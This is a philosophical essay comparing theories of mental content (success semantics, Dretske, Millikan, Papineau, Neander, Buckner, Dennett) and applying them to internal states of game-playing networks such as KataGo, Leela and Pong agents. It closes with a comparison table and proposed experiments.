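This reply is less convincing if opponents nearly always make the same mistake. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and a copy of KataGo will probably misjudge the same rings. When both players miss the danger, leaving the ring undefended does no harm. Success in those games depends on a weaker condition, that the group is safe or the opponent won't see how to capture it. This condition guarantees success just as safety does, so Whyte's formula doesn't rule it out. One could rule it out by making the goal a position that wins against any reply,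 but that is a stricter goal than winning the game. Both conditions were false for the rings that the adversary captured, so the choice between them makes no difference in those cases.

The problem is worse for Nanay. If every opponent overlooks the capture, the ring's safety doesn't raise the probability of success, so it can't be the correctness condition of S. If half the opponents notice the danger, safety raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, so it can be. The content of S would then depend on which opponents we include.

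Some weaknesses of an opponent do belong in the content of an agent's state. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a Pong agent with an unreturnable shot like the one Greydanus and colleagues found, always aimed at the upper or lower part of the board. The built-in opponent has the same weakness in every game, so the agent's success isn't luck. A state that leads to the shot plausibly means that the opponent can't reach the ball in time, and it would be false against a faster opponent. Blackburn needs to distinguish reliable success of this kind from lucky success, but as González de Prado Salas argues, he can't do that by counting how often each occurs.

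KataGo may also succeed because search corrects its network. If search finds the capture in time and KataGo defends the ring, the success doesn't count in favour of S, because S supported a different move. On Whyte's view, S keeps its content because without that correction it would make KataGo play elsewhere, much as a Leela state can keep its content in a forgotten puzzle.

Nanay's theory covers only the last state before an action. When KataGo searches, that state is the number of visits each move received, so his theory gives S content only if KataGo plays without search. This seems wrong if the whole program is the agent. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something like acting for reasons, which is a reason to think the whole program is the agent.

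### Estimates of winning

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% while its ring was in danger. Such an estimate isn't a full belief, and Dokic and Engel limit success semantics to full beliefs.

Suppose KataGo wins 95% of the time if it defends its ring. If it plays elsewhere, it wins 99% of the time when the ring is safe and never when the ring is in danger. If it is 60% confident that the ring is safe, playing elsewhere gives it a 0.6 × 0.99 = 59.4% chance of winning, so it should defend. It should play elsewhere only if its confidence is above 0.95/0.99, or about 96%. But defending is the better move only if the ring is in danger, so Whyte's formula would give KataGo's state the content "the ring is in danger", even though KataGo is 60% confident that the ring is safe.

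Weng Hong Tang raises this kind of problem for success semantics in a paper summarised on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Brandom's article. Someone whose belief has a strength of 0.5 may do something that would fulfil their desires only if the belief were false. Tang makes a related objection to causal theories and teleosemantics in *Intentionality and Partial Belief*. An animal that is 70% confident there is food on its right may go left, where there might be much better food, but go right at 80% confidence. A theory of content has to distinguish these two states, although both are about food on the right.

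Dokic and Engel would start from what the agent does when it is certain, so a researcher could raise KataGo's estimate to 100% and see what it does. If KataGo then acted as though the game were won, the original state would be 99% confidence that the game is won. But the network may never produce an estimate of 100% by itself, and extreme edits can have misleading effects. Tang considers a similar repair for the causal and teleological theories, treating partial beliefs as if they were full ones, and finds it unsatisfactory.

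Whether the exact value of an estimate such as 99% matters to success depends on how the program uses it. A program that simply plays the move with the highest estimate will choose the same move when the estimates are 0.80 and 0.75 as when they are 0.60 and 0.55. Only the order of the estimates affects what it does, so success can determine only a comparative content for them, such as "this move is better than that one".

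A program that averages its estimates during search uses more than their order. Suppose move A leads to two positions with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, and move B to two positions with estimates of 0.55. The averages are 0.5 and 0.55, so B looks better. If we square all the estimates, their order stays the same, but the averages become 0.41 and about 0.30, and A looks better. The gaps between estimates therefore affect the program's success. Adding 0.05 to every estimate wouldn't change which average is higher, so the choice between moves doesn't determine their overall level. If the program also resigned whenever its estimate fell below 5%, the level would matter too.

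One could also treat the estimate as a forecast and check how often the program wins from such positions. The result again depends on the opponent. An estimate of 99% might be about right against a copy of KataGo, but it was badly wrong against the adversary. Whyte, Blackburn and Nanay give no truth condition for the 99%. Blackburn's theory can at least identify which position an estimate is about, because it covers reference, though not degrees of confidence.

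### Activations that act together

So far U and S have been single states, but in a real network many activations usually act together. In the maze agent, for instance, 11 channels helped direct the mouse to the cheese. Suppose that a Pong paddle moves up when the sum of two activations, x and y, is greater than 1. If x is 0.6 and y is 0.7, the paddle moves up, but neither activation would move it alone.

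Whyte can separate beliefs that act together by comparing the actions they lead to, but this assumes that we already know what the individual beliefs are. We can also describe the same two activations, x and y, by their sum, x + y, and their difference, x − y. Only the sum affects the paddle, so only the sum has a truth condition. By itself, x may have no meaning, like the letter *b* in "ball".

Nanay's requirement that a correct state should help the agent regardless of what else is in its mind leads to the same conclusion. Increasing x does not help the agent if y is very low, but the sum of x and y moves the paddle regardless of how much each contributes. Shojaeenejad suggests combining the two approaches by starting with whole sets of beliefs, as Whyte does, and requiring only that their truth make success more likely. This seems to suit neural networks, since researchers can test the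 effect of a group of activations before they know how to divide it up.

Blackburn's version works best when a network has parts that play a similar role in many decisions. Leela has a separate list of activations for each square. If the list for h4 affects many different moves whose success regularly depends on what is on h4, the list refers to h4. KataGo's state S might have no such parts, because the two channels that Wang and colleagues found changed across the whole board at once.

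### Facts that follow from the board

González de Prado Salas, like the defenders of success semantics, treats the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. This suits the belief that there is water in a flask, since there might not have been any, but not beliefs about what follows from a board position.

In the counter game, a player facing a multiple of three loses against good play. "Ten is a multiple of three" is false in every possible world. So is the Go statement "the ring in this position is safe" if the position allows a capture that no defence can prevent. If a statement's content is the set of worlds where it is true, both statements would have the same content, the empty set, although one is about counters and the other about Go. All correct statements about what follows from a position would likewise share one content, the set of all worlds.

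The remedy is to let the content distinguish positions. The agent might have faced a different pile, so the content of its state can be a set of pile sizes, {3, 6, 9, …}. The state is true if the current pile size is in that set. With ten counters the state is false, but its content is not empty, because the state would have been true with nine.

Success semantics naturally provides such sets of positions. KataGo leaves many groups undefended, which works in some positions and not in others. The positions where it works make up the content of S. Whyte's formula already covers these positions, because it includes what the agent would do in positions other than the current one. Nanay's formula makes sense only if we apply it across positions. In any one position a group is either safe or not, so one of the two probabilities he compares would be conditional on something impossible and therefore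 undefined. Blackburn can explain a group's survival by its two eyes, without mentioning possible worlds.

Contents of this kind are still coarse. "The pile is a multiple of three" and "the player to move will lose against good play" are true of exactly the same piles, so we can't use success in this game to decide between them. A person can believe one without the other. We could ascribe just one of them to the agent if it also used the state for another task, such as dividing the counters equally among three boxes.

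### A ball, an array or a screen

Pong has numbers in a computer's memory and a few bright pixels on a screen, but no ball in the ordinary sense, so it may seem arbitrary to say that U is about a ball.

The picture on the screen is the easiest candidate to exclude. Suppose researchers alter the picture the agent receives so that the ball appears high when it is low in the game. The agent moves up and misses. Its success depends on where the ball is in the game, so the content of U concerns the game and not the picture.

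It is harder to rule out that the agent's state represents a number in memory rather than the ball's height. In the Atari version, the ball is high exactly when a particular byte has certain values, so moving up succeeds under either description. But another program could store the ball's height somewhere else, and the agent's moves would work just as well there. The ball plays the same role in all these programs, since the agent loses a point when it gets past the paddle. Whyte can appeal to this shared role because his formula covers actions the agent hasn't taken, and Blackburn can because the role explains the agent's success in all the programs. Nanay would probably accept both descriptions, as he does with Archibald Leach and Cary Grant, because the same movement succeeds under either.

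For KataGo the alternatives are the game of Go and the array of numbers that describes the board. During self-play they can't differ, because the program's record *is* the game. They could differ if a person copied the moves from a wooden board and entered one stone in the wrong place. KataGo might then fail to defend a group that is safe in its record but not on the wooden board. If success means winning on the wooden board, S is false. But KataGo's training rewarded only the results of recorded games. If its goal comes from training, S is true of the recorded game, and the person who entered the stone made the mistake.

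## How do rival theories of content read the same states?

According to success semantics, a state's content depends on the actions it leads to. On most rival theories, it depends instead on what triggers the state or how the system came to have it, and on one recent proposal, it depends on what people use the system for. Depending on the theory, the same state can be true, false or meaningless.

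### Horses, and cows at night

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Under Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a state carries the information that a horse is present only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of a horse given that state is 1. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that others require only that the state raise the probability of a horse. Goldstein and Levinstein also treat accurate probes as evidence that a network carries information. Their main example is the Othello network, where nonlinear probes got only 1.7% of squares wrong.

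*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about research on neural networks, explains the difficulty with a classic example. Someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Suppose the state behind this mistake has been active 100 times, 95 times because of a horse and five times because of a cow at night. Then

P(horse | state) = 0.95, but P(horse or cow at night | state) = 1.

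On Dretske's strict definition, the state carries only the information "horse or cow at night", which was true all 100 times. On the looser definition, it carries information about horses, but also about large animals and about horses-or-cows-at-night. Nothing singles out "horse", so the disjunction problem arises again.

According to the dialogue, a researcher might probe for a state that is active exactly when a horse is present. The network's real horse state would fail this test because it is also active for some cows. The researcher might then conclude that the state has two meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong.

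Dretske hoped to exclude the cows by counting only what the state correlated with while the animal was learning. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, objects that learners also make mistakes during learning, and that people keep improving their concepts for decades. If the theory accepts imperfect correlations to allow for this, too many contents qualify again.

### States that learning recruits

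In later work, Dretske said that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can therefore be wrong, because a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

Dretske thought that learning could supply such functions, and Butlin illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already has a state that is active when a red pellet is in view. Eating the pellets is rewarding, so learning connects this state to pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. In Dretske's terms, learning has *recruited* the state as an indicator. Learning did something very similar in Norton's Pong agents, whose image-processing layers were untrained, so it could only select among those layers' responses.

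This leaves open what the state has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's own example of a sea bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it down along the Earth's magnetic field to mud with little oxygen, where it thrives. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up and dies. Its magnets have either wrongly indicated the way to low oxygen or correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured the magnets because they indicated the way to low oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so both descriptions fit their function.

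Dretske suggested that a state represents the more distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem.

Butlin also points out that learning with labelled examples meets Dretske's conditions. AlexNet learned to classify images from labelled pictures. Its panda activations came to cause the answer "panda" because they correlated with pandas, but nobody would call AlexNet an agent. Unlike a label, a reward doesn't specify the right action. It only makes the actions that led to it more likely. Natural selection also preserves traits that worked without specifying them in advance, which is why reward training fits so well with theories that base content on past selection.

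The board-game networks fit less well. AlphaZero's policy head learns to copy the probabilities that its search produces, which is closer to learning from labels. The network's internal states may therefore have the function of predicting the search's output, and may help to win games only by doing that.

### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look at the part of a system that responds to a state, which Millikan calls the state's *consumer*. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) introduces the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up. Looking up protects them if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set it off most of the time. False alarms only waste effort. The call gets its function from the occasions when it helped, just as sperm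 have the function of fertilising an egg although nearly all of them fail.

In Papineau's general formula, a state R leads its consumer to behave in way B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

This is close to Whyte's formula, except that E comes from past selection. It also raises the question of which effect counts as the end. A frog's snapping gets it a fly, which fills its stomach, which nourishes it and eventually helps it to reproduce. Papineau answers that each part of an organism has a *specific* function, which is the most immediate effect that part is responsible for. If the frog catches a fly in its mouth but the fly never reaches its stomach, the part that aims the tongue has still done its job.

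In Pong, the part of the network that positions the paddle would have the job of meeting the ball, whether success in the whole game means reward or winning. This usefully answers a question that success semantics left open, but only if the network has reasonably distinct parts.

Karen Neander instead bases a state's content on what the state was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to that. The frog's state therefore means "something small, dark and moving" on Neander's theory, and "frog food" on Millikan's.

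Paul Pietroski's story of the *kimu* shows how much these approaches can disagree. The kimu are imaginary animals whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu see red and like it, so they climb the hills to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf. The kimu's inner state responds to red, but it spread because it helped them avoid predators. Millikan accepts that the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski finds this absurd for an animal that may never have seen a snorf, and on Neander's theory the state means "red".

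Neander adds a rule for chains of causes, because without it her theory would imply that we see only light, not chairs. If a system was selected for responding to a near cause because doing so was a way of responding to a more distant one, its state represents the distant cause. The rule matters for Pong because the ball's movements cause the opponent's.

### Past selection or present success?

Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly, across different inputs and circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have stabilised these outcomes, unless someone designed the system to produce them. Shea calls them *task functions*. On his view, a state gets its content from the relation to the world that helps explain how the system achieves these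 outcomes.

That relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence. The Sokoban agent's path channels are a good candidate for structural correspondence, because they have the same layout as the board.

All these theories except the purely informational one appeal to history, which success semantics can do without. Suppose a faulty computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match KataGo's weights exactly. A program using them would play just like KataGo. Whyte's formula would give its states the same contents as KataGo's if we could say what its goal was, but a theory based on past selection would give them none. Such a theory can still give contents to the states of an ordinary copy of KataGo, because the copy's weights result from the original's training.

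Philosophers discuss this problem through Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp. Papineau concedes that Swampman would seem to have thoughts, but argues that no such being exists and that all real systems with representations have a history of selection. He also says that we can't in practice understand a complex system without asking what its parts are for. We could define a watch as anything portable that shows the time, but we would gain nothing, since people designed every real watch to do that.

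The first reply works for game agents, since a network like KataGo won't arise by accident. The second is weaker, because researchers found the maze agent's cheese channels by examining the finished network and confirmed their role by editing it. Knowing about the training helped explain why the mouse often ignored the cheese, but the experiments didn't depend on a history of each channel.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*. They argue that reinforcement learning produces states whose success depends on reward, not on an accurate description of the world. Unlike a frog's "fly detector", an estimate of future reward isn't a response to an object, so they think neither informational theories nor teleosemantics can explain its content.

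This seems right about theories that begin with a stimulus, but Papineau's begins with what a state is for, and training gives a value head a definite job. Suppose it can't tell 100 training positions apart, and the player to move went on to win 99 of them. If v is its estimate of the chance of winning, its total squared error is

99(1 − v)² + v²,

which is smallest at v = 0.99. Training therefore selects estimates for matching how often such positions led to a win. That gives "99%" a standard of correctness, which success semantics couldn't provide.

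The standard is relative to the training games, however, so an estimate could meet it and still be badly wrong against the adversary.

### How the agent would correct itself

On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever the agent's own learning would lead that state to track better, if it changed the state at all. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark, for example, can walk over with a torch, discover the mistake, and perhaps be more careful next time. A three-year-old who calls a tiger a "big kitty" can already have the concept of a cat, because further experience will teach the child to tell cats from tigers.

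The agent must be able to detect its own errors by comparing what it predicts it will perceive with what it then perceives. If it mistakes a plastic duck for a real one, expects quacking and feathers, and gets neither, it has evidence of a mistake without anyone telling it the right answer. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets, however often they turn out not to be flies, has no content of this kind. Buckner allows that it may have simpler kinds, which come from evolution or basic conditioning.

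Most game agents resemble the frog once their training is over, because their weights no longer change. Even during training, learning from reward alone isn't enough for Buckner, who requires learning from errors in prediction. World models such as IRIS, which learn by predicting the next frame, fit his theory better than policies do. KataGo's value head also learns from prediction errors, but only from errors in predicting the final result.

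The theory also depends on the environment in which learning would continue. KataGo might never correct its mistake about rings if it played only copies of itself, but it would have to if it played opponents that capture them.

### What people use the system for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the content of an AI system's states depends on human purposes. A system's *deployment function* is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. The function of a part of the system is whatever that part does to contribute to the deployment function.

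Under the proposal, a part can have a function even if nobody understands it. Ancient Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and theirs did because minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist cracks. The builders couldn't have known about the plates, but according to the proposal, forming them was the minerals' function. An activation could likewise have the function of carrying information about the ball even though no engineer put it there.

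The main argument for this view is that researchers usually want to know why a system works or fails at what people use it for now, which may differ from what it learned in training. For example, people use KataGo to analyse their own games and find out who would win with good play. A 99% win estimate for a player with a doomed ring is wrong for that purpose, even if it correctly forecasts the result of self-play.

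A drawback is that identical copies of KataGo could have states with different contents if their owners used them differently. The proposal also can't explain how human purposes get their own content, which matters for a general theory of the mind, though perhaps less for a theory of game agents.

### Dennett's chess computer

Daniel Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. We don't have to find any contents inside the machine. He introduced this way of predicting behaviour, which he calls the intentional stance, in 1971 with the example of a chess computer. Predicting the computer's next move from its circuits or its program would be hopelessly slow. It is much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a good move.

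Dennett also mentions a programmer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This could be a good description of how the program plays even if no such rule is written in its code. So a probe wouldn't settle whether the description is right, whether it succeeded or failed.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) formalises a version of this idea mathematically. An interpretation of a system consists of an environment the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success there. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

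McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. If success is equally likely whatever the system does, anything it does is optimal, so even a stone can count as pursuing a goal. Any system that never acts at random also has a less trivial interpretation, which makes its actual behaviour the only optimal choice. But many other interpretations usually fit the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues see this as a strength, because taking the intentional stance is a choice.

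Beliefs in their framework also change oddly. After each step, the system can count as updating both on what it has observed and on not having succeeded yet, even if it has succeeded. This is because one success is enough, so its further choices matter only if it hasn't had one.

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea calls this kind of approach *instrumentalist* and contrasts it with *realist* theories, which look for representations inside the system. Instrumentalists find beliefs and goals in a pattern of behaviour, so those beliefs and goals have to fit together reasonably well. Representations inside a system don't have to fit together, and one part of the system may undermine another part's goals. Shea concludes that realists should require an agent to have some way of making its internal states work together.

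Leela illustrates the difference. In a forgotten puzzle, its policy ranks another move above the winning one, although its value head usually rates the position after the winning move higher. A realist can say that the network contains states that favor different moves. Search usually resolves the conflict by using the evaluations to correct the policy, so it is arguably the kind of mechanism Shea has in mind.

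### Four cases

The table applies the theories to four cases. The first is the score, which never affects the paddle in the imaginary Pong network. The second is the state U, which moves the paddle up when the opponent's paddle is high, as it is in this case, while the ball is low. The third is Leela's state on h4 in a forgotten puzzle, and the fourth is the supposed state S that leads KataGo to leave a doomed ring undefended.

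| Theory | Unused score | Pong shortcut (U) | Forgotten puzzle | KataGo's ring (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | The score: true | Opponent's paddle is high: true | Rook on h4 is strong, or something looser: true | Safe group or doomed ring: true |
| Dretske's functions | No content | Ball or opponent's paddle: unsettled | Rook gives mate: true | Safe or high looped count: unsettled |
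| Millikan, Papineau, Shea | No content | Ball is high: false | Rook gives mate: true | Group is safe: false |
| Neander | No content | Ball is high: false | A pattern of pieces: true | High looped count: true |
| Buckner, if learning continued | No content | Ball is high: false | Rook gives mate: true | Group is safe: false |
| Deployment functions | No content | Ball is high: false | Rook gives mate: true | Group is safe: false |
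| Intentional stance | No belief | Several readings fit | No belief that the sacrifice wins | Group is safe: false |
| Success semantics | No content | Ball is high: false | Rook gives mate: true | Group is safe: false |

Only the informational theory gives the unused score content, because the unused score correlates perfectly with the real one. Learning never recruited it and no part of the network uses it, so it has no function on any of the theories based on selection. It doesn't help the agent win, so it has no deployment function either, unless someone attaches a probe and uses the network as a scoreboard. Buckner's agent has no reason to revise it during play. The paddle moves the same way whatever the score, so attributing a belief about the score wouldn't improve our predictions.

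U correlates best with the opponent's paddle, so on the informational theory it is true even when the agent misses. For Dretske, U is like the bacterium's magnets, because training favoured it for following the ball by following the paddle. On consumer-based theories, U represents the ball, because moving up was rewarded only when it helped to return the ball. Shea's theory gives the same result, because U's correlation with the ball explains the successful returns, and so does the deployment view if people want the agent to win. Neander's rule also favours the ball, because the ball causes the opponent's paddle to move. An agent that kept learning against an opponent that stands still would probably come to follow the ball, as Buckner's theory requires. The intentional stance allows either a false belief about the ball or a strange desire to line up with the opponent.

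On most theories, the state on h4 in the forgotten puzzle is true, because the rook would give mate there. On the informational theory, its content may be looser, since probes don't find the third move in every puzzle. Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Shea can take its content from the training positions where it helped the network choose well. For Neander, it means the arrangement of pieces it responds to. A user who wants good moves gives it the function of finding such mates, and further learning would presumably make it better at this. But someone who takes the intentional stance towards the network alone has no reason to say the network believes that the sacrifice wins, because the network plays a different move. The same person would say that the full engine believes this once its search has found the sacrifice.

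The theories differ most clearly on KataGo's ring. If S is active for both safe groups and doomed rings, then on the informational theory it is true of both. Dretske's theory doesn't settle whether S represents safety or the looped count, assuming Wu's explanation is right. On Neander's, S represents the count, because the network responds to that and can't detect safety in any other way. On Millikan's, Papineau's and Shea's, S represents safety, because S exists as a result of leaving groups undefended usually working, and that worked because the groups were safe. Players who use KataGo to win or to analyse games also need it to detect safety. Training against opponents who capture rings would push S toward detecting it, though such training has so far worked only unevenly. The intentional stance leads to the same verdict without needing S, because the simplest way to predict that KataGo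 will play elsewhere is to say that it wrongly thinks the ring is safe.

Success semantics agrees with the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Shea in all four cases. They agree because reward training keeps states that led to success, and the conditions under which those states succeeded in training usually bring success afterwards, so past selection and present success determine the same content.

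### Experiments that would separate the theories

Researchers could build an artificial version of the kimu to separate Neander's theory from those of Millikan and Papineau. In a simple game, the agent must catch falling balls, and a lamp lights up above the place where each ball will land. A list written before the game sets both the landing places and the lamp's positions, so the ball doesn't cause the lamp to light. If the agent learns to follow the lamp, its state represents the lamp on Neander's theory. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, as on success semantics, it represents where the ball will land. When the researchers then light the lamp above the wrong place, the state will be true on Neander's theory and false on the others.

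Two Pong agents could show where theories based on history differ from the intentional stance. One would be rewarded for returning the ball, and the other for lining up its paddle with the opponent's. Against the normal opponent, they might learn to play in almost the same way. Suppose they also behaved identically when the opponent stood still. On Papineau's theory, the first agent's state would then be false and the second's true. The formal version of the intentional stance would have to allow the same interpretations for both, because it depends only on behaviour. Success semantics could treat the two states differently or alike, depending on whether the agents' goals come from their training or from what they do now.

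A feature's history can also conflict with its present use inside a single network. Researchers often save versions of a network during training, so they could look for a feature that affected the agent's moves early on but no longer does. Such a feature would be like an emu's wings, which are left over from ancestors that flew. It has no content under success semantics, and would have none under theories that count only recent selection. It might still have content under a theory that counts all past selection.

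Buckner's theory needs a different test, in which an agent that predicts what it will see keeps learning after its Pong opponent stops moving. If U gradually came to follow the ball, that would support "the ball is high" as its content. But the agent might instead develop a new state for the ball while U continued to follow the opponent's paddle. In that case, U would have represented the paddle all along, even if the agent's play improved just as much.

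For KataGo, the most useful experiment would test what S responds to. If S responded to the closed shape of a ring and not to a looped count, Neander's theory would have to give it a different content. S would still mean that the group is safe under Millikan's theory, Papineau's theory and success semantics, as long as S's effects on KataGo's moves stayed the same.
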